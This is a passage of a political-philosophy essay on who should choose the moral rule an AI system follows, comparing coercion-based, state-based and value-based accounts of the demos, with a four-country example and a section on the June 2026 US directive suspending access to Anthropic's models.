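In 2008, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh used the coercion version to reach another sweeping conclusion. James's *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* sets out the argument.

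1. A person is autonomous only if she can form and pursue her own projects, has an adequate range of worthwhile options, and is independent of other people's will.
2. Coercion takes away her independence, so a state that coerces her owes her a justification.
3. In a democracy, the justification has to come through her actual participation. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have agreed to the law.
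4. A state's border laws threaten all foreigners with force if they cross without permission.
5. Foreigners should therefore take part in making those laws.

No state could then settle its border policy alone. Abizadeh concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded, so humanity as a whole would have to approve the boundaries of any smaller electorate. He applies the fourth step even to people who have never thought of crossing. A prisoner who enjoys prison and never tries to leave is still coerced, and Abizadeh thinks the same is true of a Zambian with no wish to enter the United States.

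Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing people from doing something is different from coercing them. Coercion forces a person to do a particular thing, while prevention rules out one option and leaves others open. He imagines a Scottish landowner who posts armed guards to keep visitors off a remote island. The guards limit people's freedom, but the people they turn away still have plenty of other worthwhile things to do. In the same way, he argues, a foreigner who has adequate options at home or in other countries keeps her autonomy when one state shuts her out, so that state does not owe her a vote.

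Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers that the law against murder also rules out one action and leaves many others open. By Miller's test, that law would not be coercive, and much of the criminal law would need no democratic justification. Abizadeh adapts one of Miller's own examples. Jane does not coerce Peter by telling him she will not come with him to a certain Thai restaurant, but she does if she threatens to kill him or lock him up for going there, however many other restaurants he could choose. Miller had made much the same criticism of the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1989.

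Another critic objects that philosophers who defend border controls don't ask how officials will enforce them. *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), cites the 2018 policy under which United States officials took migrant children from the adults travelling with them. The word "prevention" understates what those officials did.

James accepts that border laws are coercive but denies that they coerce every foreigner. When he taught in a maximum-security prison, he had to submit personal details in advance and let guards search him at the gate, but the prison in the town where he now lives does not coerce him when he cycles past. Border law, he argues, similarly coerces a foreigner only when she takes steps to enter, for instance by applying for a visa. Even then, he thinks, she has no automatic right to vote, because a state owes a vote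 only to people who come under its power involuntarily and indefinitely.

This is a better reply than Miller's because it does not have to deny that armed guards coerce people. But it handles deterrence badly. A woman who longs to emigrate may never apply because she knows that officials would refuse her. The border has shaped her life more than that of a tourist who applies and gets in, yet on James's account only the tourist counts as subjected to it.

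### An argument from the meaning of democracy

In his paper for Bowman's collection, Andrić defends the principle without relying on the value of individual autonomy. He starts from the common idea that democracy is government of the people by the same people, and treats this as part of what "democracy" means.

1. One group ought to be entitled to govern another if and only if the two groups have exactly the same members.
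2. In a democracy, governing people means making democratic decisions over them. A group ought therefore to be entitled to make such a decision if and only if its members are the people over whom it decides.
3. Democratic decision-making gives every member of the deciding group an equal right to take part.
4. A person should therefore be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if the group makes that decision over her.

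The all-subjected principle follows if deciding "over" people means binding or coercing them. If it means affecting their interests, the same steps lead to the all-affected principle, as Andrić acknowledges. He thinks the first reading is closer to what "govern" normally means, and he tests both on examples. In one, a state wants to demolish an old church to build housing, but people in a neighbouring state regard the church as holy. Most of us would let the state that wants the housing decide alone, although its decision affects people in the neighbouring state.

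Two other examples seem to favour the rival principle. In one, a state votes to wage war on its neighbour. In the other, it votes to build heavy industry on the border, where the wind will carry pollution over the neighbour's cities. Andrić asks us to imagine that the neighbours vote too, but lose because there are fewer of them. The war and the pollution would still be wrong, so he argues that the neighbours' lack of a vote cannot be what makes either wrong.

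This shows that a vote would not excuse the war, but it does not show that the neighbours had no right to vote on it. An act can be wrong for two reasons. Suppose a government denies the vote to a minority of its own people and then passes a law persecuting that minority. The law would have been just as wrong if the minority had voted and lost, but they still had a right to vote, as Andrić's own principle implies. In the industrial example, if the smoke were unpleasant but harmless, neighbours who had taken part in the decision and lost would have much less to complain about.

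Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen object that one vote among millions gives nobody control over their own life. Andrić answers that the group governs itself without any single member having to be in control. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen respond that a group would still govern itself if it left one person out. Andrić replies that it would then govern itself only incompletely, just as a student who gets one exam question wrong has not answered everything correctly.

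Even if this argument succeeds, it identifies who would have to vote for an AI developer's decision to be democratic, but does not establish that the decision has to be democratic. Andrić accepts that someone could reject his answer and say she favours something other than democracy. A company that has never claimed to be a democracy could say the same. To give the public a claim on the company, supporters of the principle have to show that the company's rule subjects people to power that needs justifying.

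### The assistant that will not buy meat

Steingrüber and Baum separate two kinds of power that a developer might have over users. A person with authority can give others a duty by telling them to do something, as a teacher can with pupils. A person with coercive power can restrict what others are free to do. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without commanding them to slow down. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think coercion is the more pressing worry.

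The legal-duty version of the principle is hard to apply to an AI system's moral rule. Beckman would count a company's internal rules as law if the company had procedures for making and interpreting them. But a rule about what to do when moral theories disagree governs the system's behaviour and gives users no duties. Only the employees who build and test the system have a duty to follow it. If people get a vote because they have a duty under the rule, the demos consists of those employees.

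The coercion version is more promising, and Steingrüber and Baum's four conditions apply to it. The first is that developers can coerce users through a system's constraints. The coercer would be whoever sets the constraints, and the system would only be the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with a bank account. If an assistant won't buy meat but its owner can easily buy it some other way, he is no more coerced than a customer of a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if everyone has to shop through this assistant, or can avoid it only with great difficulty, the company has taken away his freedom to buy meat.

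The second condition is that the coercion would be unjustified. Steingrüber and Baum point out that someone too unsure about morality to justify the constraint may also be too unsure to say that coercion is wrong. They suggest that we can be more certain of some moral claims than of others, but this may not be enough in the meat example. If animals have the same moral standing as people, stopping the purchase resembles stopping an assault, and few of us think that an attacker has to agree before we stop him. So theories that disagree about meat also disagree about whether the owner has a complaint.

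The third condition is that a democratic process could justify the coercion. Apart from the worry that the process itself needs justifying, Steingrüber and Baum fear that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI system. Whoever filled the gaps would impose constraints that nobody had agreed to, and the original problem would return. This difficulty affects a search for consensus more than it affects a majority vote. A vote between maximising expected choiceworthiness (rule X) and following the favourite theory (rule Y) will produce a definite answer unless there is a tie, but the losing side will have to live under a rule it voted against.

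The fourth condition is that leaving the choice to experts could not prevent the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum doubt this, mainly because competition between systems with different constraints might prevent coercion no matter who chooses the rule. They recommend safeguards against monopolies and against systems that are too similar. The second safeguard matters as much as the first, since five companies whose assistants all refuse to buy meat would leave the owner no better off than one. A user also has to notice a constraint before she can avoid it. She will notice that her assistant does not buy meat, but she may not know whether it follows X or Y.

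### Three ways of deploying the system

Whether a deployment counts as coercive depends on both the account of coercion and the kind of deployment. The table applies three tests to a chatbot with several good rivals, a system that people cannot in practice do without, and a system that the law requires them to use. The first test is Steingrüber and Baum's, the second comes from Abizadeh's discussion of threats, and the third is Miller's.

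| Deployment | Can people easily do without it? | Does anyone threaten force? | Does anyone compel an action or leave people too few options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with rivals | Yes, so no coercion | No | No |
| Practical standard | No, so coercion is possible | No | Only if the constraints seriously narrow people's lives |
| Compulsory by law | No, so coercion is possible | Yes, if the state enforces the law with penalties | Yes, because the law compels people to use it |

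The compulsory system is the clearest case. Suppose country B's parliament requires all residents to order food through the system, perhaps to enforce rationing. Neither B nor the company could have put them in this position alone. The company wrote the constraint, but people could avoid it until parliament made the system compulsory. Parliament could end the coercion by repealing its law, or refuse to make any system compulsory until the people of B had chosen that system's moral rule.

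In the four-country example, if only B makes the system compulsory, B's 60 million adults are the demos. Y wins by 33 million votes to 27 million (55%). Users in A and C have no vote because they can still stop using the system. This will seem unfair to them if the company runs one rule everywhere, since 33 million people in B would decide how the system treats 50 million users in A. Supporters of the principle can answer that people who dislike a rule they are free to avoid have no more claim to a vote than the customers of the vegan supermarket.

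A system that has become the practical standard is harder to deal with, because the demos depends on the market. If people in both A and B find the system impossible to avoid, the adults of both countries form the demos, and X wins, as it did when A admitted B's adults to its own vote. If a good rival then becomes available in A, people there can leave, so they lose their votes. The demos shrinks to B, and Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either rule. The company could influence the result by buying the rival or letting it survive.

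Somebody would also have to judge when leaving is too difficult. An owner who keeps years of records in one assistant may feel unable to switch even when five others are available. Abizadeh avoids that judgement by testing for a threat of force, but by that test even a complete private monopoly is not coercive. He allows that other ways of stopping people in advance may count as coercion. If a monopolist's refusal is one of them, applying his test also requires judging what alternatives people have.

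### People whom the system judges

Some people are subject to a system's moral rule without ever using the system. For example, a state might use one to assess visa applications. An applicant cannot take her application elsewhere, and border guards will enforce the decision, so the state is coercing her by means of the system. On Abizadeh's view, she and every other foreigner should have a say in the rules that govern her application. James would say that she becomes subject to border law once she applies, but that brief, voluntary contact with it does not entitle her to a vote. A refugee has not come under that law voluntarily, and James thinks the state owes her a stronger justification, one that treats her as a free and equal person. She would still gain a right to vote only if she stayed for a long time, so the people whom the rule keeps out would never qualify.

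A bank that refuses a loan does not usually coerce the applicant, because she can try another bank. But if every bank relies on the same AI system, she is in much the same position as the assistant's owner when all the other shops have closed. Steingrüber and Baum discuss users, but their question about alternatives also applies to loan applicants.

Miller's point about job applicants is a persuasive reason not to let the loan applicant help decide her own application, but it does not extend to a general rule for assessing millions of applications. Job applicants vote for the parliaments that pass laws against discrimination in hiring, even though they do not sit on selection committees. Similarly, if the loan applicant cannot avoid the system, the all-subjected principle can give her a vote on the system's moral rule without giving her a part in the decision about her loan.

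The people of D, who fish in waters that the system's work affects, have a weaker claim to a say. The system does not give them orders, and nobody threatens them with force or makes them use it. They therefore get no vote under either the coercion version or the legal-duty version, even if the fish disappear. Supporters of the principle can say that D's people, like the neighbours in Andrić's pollution example, have a right to just treatment whether or not they belong to the demos. D's people would still need someone to enforce that right, most likely their own government.

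## The view that existing states should decide

The all-affected and all-subjected principles both build an electorate from individual people's claims to a say. That electorate can include most of the world, or it can change whenever a company gains or loses a competitor. Some theorists instead start with the group and ask what it needs before it can govern itself democratically. They conclude that states often have it, while other groups mostly don't. On this view, each country's legislature should choose the moral rule that an AI system follows in that country.

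### What a people needs to govern itself

The political theorist Sarah Song made this case in 2012. She argues that the members of a democracy have to be political equals, which is part of what democracy means, and that they need enough solidarity to make its procedures work. She objects to the two rival principles because the electorates they define are unlikely to meet either condition.

Equality requires more than an equal right to vote. People who can't read, or who fear arrest for criticising a minister, can make little use of that right, and states run most of the schools and courts that could help them. Solidarity matters because people who feel some loyalty to one another are readier to take part in politics and to trust others who do, and Song thinks the state is now the main place where strangers have such ties. The state also keeps participation stable, because citizens know before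 a decision who will vote on it and who represents them, and so they know whom to blame afterwards.

A new electorate for each decision would lack all this. A fisher in country D of the four-country example might vote with 300 million people on an AI system's moral rule in March, and with a different 40 million on a dam in June. No one would represent her long enough for her to judge how well they did it. A permanent worldwide electorate would be stable, but Song thinks such a large group would struggle to sustain solidarity and equal participation.

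Her point about size is weaker than her point about stability. India has about two thousand times as many people as Luxembourg, and both hold competitive elections. If more than a billion people can share a parliament, size alone can't show that a larger electorate would fail. The argument has to rest on the fact that the users of an AI system lack the institutions Indians have.

Miller reaches a similar conclusion by asking which combination of domain, constituency and scope would make a democracy work well. For him, political equality means an equal chance to influence decisions. A single vote can't provide that, because the minority gets nothing, but a long series of votes can. More people win than lose each time, so if the losers keep changing, each person should win more often than not. This requires the same people to decide many different issues together. It also requires their interests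 to overlap, since otherwise one bloc may win every time. A democracy in which the majority settles every cultural question in its own favour lacks political equality in Miller's sense, even if its elections are fair.

Miller adds that members of a democratic people need solidarity, because it leads them to obey laws they voted against and makes a majority reluctant to impose what others could not accept. *What makes a democratic people?*, his reply to the political theorist Rainer Bauböck, traces this solidarity to a shared national identity. He argues that living side by side is not enough, because in some divided societies near neighbours cannot cooperate at all. He would use nationality to help decide where borders should run, but would give every permanent resident inside them a vote, whatever nation they feel they belong to.

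Bauböck proposed giving membership to people whose own freedom and well-being depend on a particular community governing itself. Miller doubts that anyone can say what this dependence consists of. If it is a feeling of attachment, a devoted admirer of France who has never lived there would qualify, while monks who want only to be left alone by their government would not. Any attempt to treat an AI system's users as a people of their own would face the same difficulty, because some feel attached to the product and many would rather not think about it.

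For Miller, a one-off international vote between rule X (maximise expected choiceworthiness) and rule Y (follow the favourite theory) is close to the worst case. In the example, the adults of A, B and C would choose Y by 101 million to 99 million. The losers would have no later vote to win and little reason to trust the winners. A national parliament could offer the losing side a concession, such as a right to have a person review the system's decisions.

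### Electorates drawn by residence

Goodin argues against drawing electorates by place of residence, which he thinks made sense only while people had most of their important dealings with their neighbours. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's 2024 collection, he gives two reasons why such dealings would justify a shared electorate. When people care what their neighbours do, each can gain by deciding jointly. And people who deal with each other constantly save effort by agreeing on standing rules, much as a firm does by employing staff instead of hiring day labourers. Neither reason depends on where people live, so both apply equally to people who have such dealings at a distance.

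Goodin imagines a country like Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853, but so isolated that nothing it did affected anyone elsewhere. The same people would get the vote there whether it went to residents, to everyone whose interests were affected, or to everyone subject to the law. He thinks few places have ever been that isolated, since even the Vikings had settlements from Greenland to Asia Minor, and that states today are nothing like it.

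Goodin also suspects that people who defend the present franchise are protecting a privilege. One of his examples is the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who in 1887 proposed a political union of the white English-speaking peoples. Dicey was famous, and his idea appealed to the racial loyalties of the time, but it got nowhere. Goodin concludes that people want to keep the electorate as it is, whatever the principle. But the episode also fits Miller's view. People may not have trusted their supposed kin across an ocean in the way they trusted those who shared their parliament.

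A better reply in Song's defense is that her argument does not depend on who deals with whom. A trader in Lagos and the family next door rely on the same courts and can vote out the same government, even if she never speaks to them and speaks to suppliers in Shanghai every day. She has nothing comparable in common with the suppliers.

Goodin would answer that people can build common institutions where they are missing. States grew by merging smaller units, which often kept control of local matters. He proposes doing this again, with a higher tier of government that has limited powers and gives outsiders a vote only on matters that affect them. The dispute is then about whether people need a shared identity before they can govern themselves together, or acquire one by doing so. Miller calls this the main debate about solidarity and does not settle it. He says the answer may depend on how much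 we expect of democracy, since deciding by discussion takes more trust than counting votes.

The history of states gives Goodin some support, because many governments created a national identity through schools and armies long after they had drawn the borders. But this usually took generations, and a developer has to choose a rule much sooner. A decision in the next few years could rely on the existing parliaments that Song and Miller point to, but not on the one Goodin proposes, which is still only a plan.

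Both sides have a reason to avoid a special electorate that exists only to choose an AI system's moral rule. Goodin thinks one vote each is fair when a body decides many kinds of issue, because a person with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. With a single-purpose body, such as a school board, some people may always have less at stake than others.

### Borders made by force

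Wars and colonial treaties produced many of today's borders. If a battle determined who belongs to an electorate, it is hard to see why that electorate's decisions should have any special authority.

Algeria is a difficult case for anyone who would leave decisions to existing states. Before independence in 1962, France governed it as part of France. Miller asks us to suppose, contrary to fact, that every adult there had enjoyed full voting rights. The all-subjected principle would then have been satisfied, since everyone under French law could vote on it. Many people would still have thought that Algerians should govern Algeria. He says the same of Ireland in the nineteenth century, when its voters sent members to the parliament in London.

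Miller uses these cases against the all-subjected principle, but they also count against a simple rule that existing states should decide, which would have favoured Paris in 1950. He therefore defends existing states only where they now contain people who can live together as political equals. Elsewhere, he would allow borders to move or a region to leave. He admits that the borders of existing states are more or less accidents of history.

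This answers the charge that the view defers to historical accident, but it has an unpleasant consequence. Suppose a government drives out a minority and the people who remain get on well. By Miller's test, the territory now contains a successful demos, and the expulsion made it more successful. Miller can reply that justice entitles the exiles to return or to receive compensation, whatever the current voters want. But someone other than those voters would then have to enforce the claim, so the existing demos cannot have final authority over its own membership.

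An AI company that applied each state's rule within that state's territory would become involved in territorial disputes. In Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, it would have to decide whose rule to follow. The easiest policy would be to follow whichever government controls a given district, but that would reward the use of force.

### A rule for each territory

If each legislature in the four-country example follows its own majority and the company can vary the system by country, A would choose X, while B and C would choose Y. The table shows how many adults in A, B and C would live under the rule they prefer with this arrangement, with two ways of choosing a single rule, and with each person choosing for herself.

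| Who chooses | Rule in A | Rule in B | Rule in C | Adults under their preferred rule (of 200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of A, for everyone | X | X | X | 99 million (49.5%) |
| One vote of all adults in A, B and C | Y | Y | Y | 101 million (50.5%) |
| Each state, for its own territory | X | Y | Y | 121 million (60.5%) |
| Each person, for herself | Either | Either | Either | 200 million (100%) |

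Letting each state choose gives 20 million more people the rule they prefer than the joint vote does. Dividing an electorate never reduces this number, because each part follows its own majority. Letting each province choose would therefore satisfy at least as many people as letting each state choose, and letting each individual choose would satisfy the most. The advantage over a joint vote is real, but a defense of states in particular needs a further reason.

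One possible reason is that a moral rule partly governs what users may do to other people. If each farmer could choose the rule for his AI purchasing agent, those who wanted the cheaper and crueller method would choose whichever rule allowed it. Legislatures exist to settle such conflicts between a person's wishes and other people's interests. But each legislature governs a particular territory, and the effects of an AI system often cross borders. A farmer in A might use an agent that follows X to buy from a supplier in B, where the rule is Y. Either country's legislature could reasonably claim authority over the transaction.

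Country D has no users, so it does not appear in the table. The system would follow X in A, and its work for A's customers could harm the waters where D's people fish, even though 80% of D's people prefer Y. Miller has a partial answer. He notes that even if fishermen should have a voice on fishing quotas, we still have to ask whether local, national or regional bodies should set them. By the same reasoning, A and D might have to decide together on the system's effects on the sea, while each kept control of other matters. Miller also accepts international rules that governments negotiate without direct democratic control. D's people would then depend on how well their government bargained, and A could refuse an agreement with little risk.

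### Governments that voters cannot remove

Song and Miller both defend states by appealing to democratic values, but many states are not democracies. Suppose B's rulers hold no elections, or only elections they cannot lose. They order the company to apply X in B, although 55% of adults there prefer Y. A simple version of the state view would treat the rulers' order as B's decision.

The arguments for the state view do not support that conclusion. Song values states that secure political equality, and B's state does not. Miller argues that people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but the 33 million people in B who support Y have no other vote to wait for. The problem with the order is that B's people had no way to make or change it. Counting how many people live under the rule they prefer does not reveal this problem, because with X in A and B and Y in C, the count is 115 million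 of the 200 million adults, which is still more than the joint vote achieves.

There is still a case for letting B's rulers decide. If they do not, the company or A's government probably will, and B's people cannot remove either. B's own officials at least know the country and have to live there. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1999 that liberal societies should tolerate some undemocratic ones, provided that they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult the main groups among their people. Miller also warns against assuming that only democratically made rules can be legitimate, although his example is regulation agreed between states.

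These points give outsiders a reason not to impose a rule on B by force, but they don't show that B's rulers speak for its people. A company may have to obey a local law as a condition of doing business, just as it pays local taxes, and it can withdraw if obeying would make it party to a serious wrong. But the company would mislead a user in B if it told her that the rule had authority over her because her own people had chosen it.

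The risk is greater if the government also controls how the rule works. Under the favourite-theory rule, whoever sets the credences determines almost everything. Rulers who set them could make obedience to the state the favourite theory. An assistant might then report a dissident to the police, even if doing so was gravely wrong according to every other theory.

Governments also vary in how democratic they are. Some hold real elections but jail a few opponents, and others consult widely without risking their power. A developer that decided which countries could choose a rule would be making a political judgement about each one without a mandate. It might do better to ask how a particular rule was made, and whether people could safely criticise it and get it changed.

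### The US directive of June 2026

A state's decisions about an AI system can also apply far beyond its territory. On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

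Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips or other hardware. Fortune (2026) called the order the most significant US government intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time.

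On 26 June the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to users worldwide again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had only ever been available to selected partners, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of them, in the US and abroad.

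The directive was about who could use the models. It did not tell Anthropic how the models should act when moral theories disagree. It also doesn't show that the government has the legal power to give such an order, or that a company would obey one without resisting. A court might treat an order about a system's moral principles very differently from an export control.

A home state's power over an AI system can reach far beyond its borders. An order from one government cut off users in every country, and neither they nor their own governments had any say in it. A government that can withdraw a system can also set conditions for its return. In this case, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safeguard, which the company admits also blocks some harmless requests during ordinary programming. The system may therefore behave differently for a programmer in Brazil because of discussions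 between an American company and American officials. The safeguard was meant for security, but a government could use the same kind of pressure in a dispute over values.

The directive also differed from the view of Song and Miller, who would define a demos by a territory and the people who live in it. The directive separated people by nationality, so a foreigner working in California was in the same group as one who had never left Kenya.

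### How far European and Chinese law reaches

The European Union's AI Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. Article 2 covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use such systems. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The Act's preamble describes a European firm that contracts work out to a firm abroad, which uses an AI system to do the work and sends back the results. The foreign firm may have to comply even if it has no other European customers.

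The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties on makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop such technology without offering it to the public there are exempt, including Chinese companies that serve only foreign users. The authorities can have a service from abroad blocked if it reaches people in the mainland and breaks the rules. The measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

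| | Whom it protects or controls | Effect on people abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (June 2026) | Stopped a US company from serving foreign nationals | Users everywhere lost access for over two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Covers systems sold or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose output is used there | Foreign companies may change a product for all their customers to avoid making two versions |
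| China's 2023 measures | Cover services to the public in mainland China | Little direct effect, although foreign companies may have to adapt or stay out |

China's measures are the closest in form to a rule for each territory, although voters cannot remove the government that issued them. The EU's legislature answers to voters, but its law also binds companies whose employees and customers elsewhere have no vote in Europe. The EU can justify this by appealing to affected interests, since these companies' systems affect Europeans. That justification supports only part of what a foreigner might want. European officials can protect people in Europe from a system made in A, but the Act does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad that it could not lawfully sell at home.

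None of these measures requires a developer to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow a favourite theory, but they show that states already claim authority over AI in several overlapping ways. If state A regulated companies based there, state B regulated systems used there, and state C regulated any output that reached its residents, one transaction could fall under three moral rules. The state view needs a way to rank such claims, and neither Song nor Miller provides one for this kind of case.

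### The case for the home state

One answer is to give priority to the company's home state, since it can enforce its decision. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and switched the models off that night. Another government could have blocked the models within its own borders, but it couldn't have changed what the company did elsewhere. A rule that nobody can enforce gives users little protection, especially if the company would profit by ignoring it.

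Citizens of the home state, A, can also vote out their government if they dislike the rule it chooses, while a company's managers answer mainly to investors. A decision by A's parliament may not be ideal for a user in B, but the parliament meets in public and its members have to give reasons. Where the system can't vary by country, someone has to choose a single rule, and a democratic government has a better claim to choose it than a board of directors.

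The events of June 2026 support the first half of this argument better than the second. An executive department gave the order, and by Anthropic's account the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it objected to the order. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe systems, and asked for a process in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described regulation of new models as ad hoc, and noted that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Voters can't easily hold officials to account for a decision whose reasons they don't know. A vote in Congress on a published rule would fit the argument much better.

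Even then, the voters would be only some of the people who live under the result. In the example, A has half of the adults in the three countries where the system operates and a third of all the people it affects. Its government loses no votes by neglecting the other 200 million. When the controls ended, the US Commerce Secretary said his office had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", Axios reported. He answers to Americans, so it would be unreasonable to expect him to weigh Kenyan or Brazilian interests equally, and Kenyans and Brazilians have no way to punish him if he doesn't.

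Supporters of the home state can reply that other countries are free to refuse the system. Refusal lets B keep the system out of its territory but gives it no influence over the rule. This option becomes less useful as the system becomes harder to do without, and it does not help D, which has no users to withdraw.

The argument from enforcement is sound within its limits, but a state can enforce a rule it did not choose, just as courts regularly enforce contracts they did not write. A's government could require the company to follow, in each country, the rule that country's legislature had properly adopted, and could fine the company for breaking it. B's people would then benefit from A's power without having to live by rules that A chose. A's voters would have to agree to this arrangement, and they could end it at any election.

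## Views that do without a single demos

The principles that favour affected people, subjected people or existing states each offer a general test of who may vote. Some philosophers think no such test exists. Others would have regulators, employees, customers or experts settle an AI system's moral rule without a public vote.

### Valentini's case against a general test

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) argues that the search for the right electorate rests on a mistake about what democracy is.

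1. Every decision raises three questions: who should make it, how they should go about it, and what the right answer is. The boundary problem concerns only the first.
2. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on the circumstances. Marc should choose which charity gets his money, because the point of a gift is that he gives it freely. A lecturer should set her own exam, because that usually produces good exams.
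3. "Democracy" is a name for a set of institutions: universal suffrage, free and fair elections, and roughly majority rule. We value them because they serve equality, stability, respect for rights and other ends, which they do in some conditions but not in others.
4. Anyone who asks which electorate is the most democratic is therefore treating a means as an end.
5. The standard principles fail as general tests. When one of them gives the right answer, it does so because other values happen to support that answer.

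She concludes that we should ask which distribution of power the relevant values support in a particular case, and accept that it will sometimes not be democratic.

Valentini's main test is her own experience in 2016. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thinks the American result mattered more for her, since she could leave Britain (and later did), but nobody could move out of reach of an American president. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. The all-affected principle implies that her exclusion from the American election should have troubled her more. The all-subjected principle doesn't clearly separate the two cases, because both countries threatened to punish her if she stole on their territory. Her attachment to Britain explains why she was upset but not why she should have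 had a vote, and she never minded missing British general elections.

She offers two explanations. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the American presidency is impossible at present. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship protected her rights, and Britain was changing the terms without asking her. She admits that the second explanation is disputable, since every member state had always been free to leave the EU.

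The same complaint could arise over an AI system. Suppose a small firm has built its business around a system that follows the favourite theory (rule Y), and the developer switches the system to maximising expected choiceworthiness (rule X). The firm can object that the developer changed the terms. This objection does not depend on the firm's country, and the developer could meet it without a vote by keeping the old version available.

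Valentini also doubts that giving people a vote is enough to bind them. She imagines a neighbourhood that holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident isn't interested and doesn't vote. The scheme wins, but he doesn't seem obliged to pay for it merely because he could have voted. A developer would be in much the same position as the neighbours if it polled its users and then told the losers that they had been consulted.

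### Bengtson's alternative

In his dissertation *Who Should Decide?*, Bengtson (2020) challenges the justification for the two main principles. If being affected by a decision or subjected to it entitles a person to a vote, some value must explain why. The usual answer is self-government, but he and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that a vote does not provide it. When a group takes over a decision that each member used to make alone, each member gains a tiny share of control over everyone else's life and loses much of the control over her own. If a woman's AI assistant used to follow her own instructions about meat and now follows a rule that 200 million people chose, she governs herself less than before, even though she voted.

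He thinks fairness does no better. If fairness means treating people alike, the organisers can satisfy it by giving no one a vote. If it means giving each person what she is owed, they first have to know whether she is owed a vote, which is the question they started with.

He would first ask why democracy is valuable, then use the answer to decide who votes. This also gives him a reply to Whelan's regress. Suppose a monarch gives everyone a vote and a fair chance to speak, and then resigns. The people's later decisions would surely be democratic, even though nobody had voted on who should be in the electorate.

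Bengtson is most drawn to the view that democracy is part of what it means for people to live together as equals. On this view, people who are socially related should make decisions together. He counts people as socially related if they can adjust their conduct to one another and hold a conversation. He concludes that future generations should have no vote today, even on climate policy, because they can't respond to us. He leaves open whether people in different countries are related closely enough to need a global democracy.

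Two users of the same AI system in different countries may never deal with each other, so sharing a product would not make them a demos. Fishing crews from A and D who work the same waters have a better claim to be related, since each crew has to respond to what the others do. But that claim would extend to other matters they need to settle between them, and might have little to do with AI.

### When values favour different groups

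Valentini and Bengtson both direct a developer's attention to the values at stake. In the four-country example, those values support different electorates.

| What the developer wants to secure | Who should then decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to everyone's interests | All adults in A, B, C and D | Y, with 60.3% |
| Self-determination for existing communities | The citizens of each country, for that country | X in A, Y in B and C |
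| Fair treatment of people who already rely on the system | Current users | X, with 55.4% |
| Equal relations among people who deal with one another | All adults in A, B and C, if trade between them is enough; otherwise each country | Y everywhere, or X in A and Y in B and C |

Valentini would weigh these values against one another and against what is feasible, but she gives no method for doing so. A company could therefore stress whichever value supported the outcome it wanted, such as loyalty to its users or equal interests. Bengtson would first settle which value makes democracy worth having. Someone who valued democracy for its good decisions would then give the vote to well-informed people, while someone who valued it for equal relations would not care how well informed voters were.

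One could object that this only moves the dispute to the value of democracy. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña defend the same approach to deciding who should vote in companies. They point out that theorists have argued about the two standard principles for forty years, so starting from the value of democracy can hardly be more controversial. They also think people with different theories can often agree on a few modest aims.

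That is a reasonable defence for most decisions. It is weaker here, because the organisers want a vote to deal with disagreement about moral questions, and anyone who chooses the voters by weighing values has to take a side in disagreements of the same kind. Valentini is probably right that no single principle fits every decision, but her view may still leave the company's managers to do the weighing.

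### No public vote inside companies

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing structures of government.
- Participation uses up resources, which leads to injustices.
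- It is morally short-sighted, and popular involvement creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy, in theory and in practice, for the injustices that prompted the demand.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Food safety shows the appeal of relying on legislatures and regulators rather than direct public participation. The public doesn't vote on a bakery's recipes. Parliament passes a law, inspectors enforce it, and people who dislike the result can complain to their representatives. Inspectors can demand records and close a kitchen, which a panel of volunteers could not do. Participation also takes time, and a retired engineer can attend a consultation on a model's moral rules more easily than a nurse who works night shifts.

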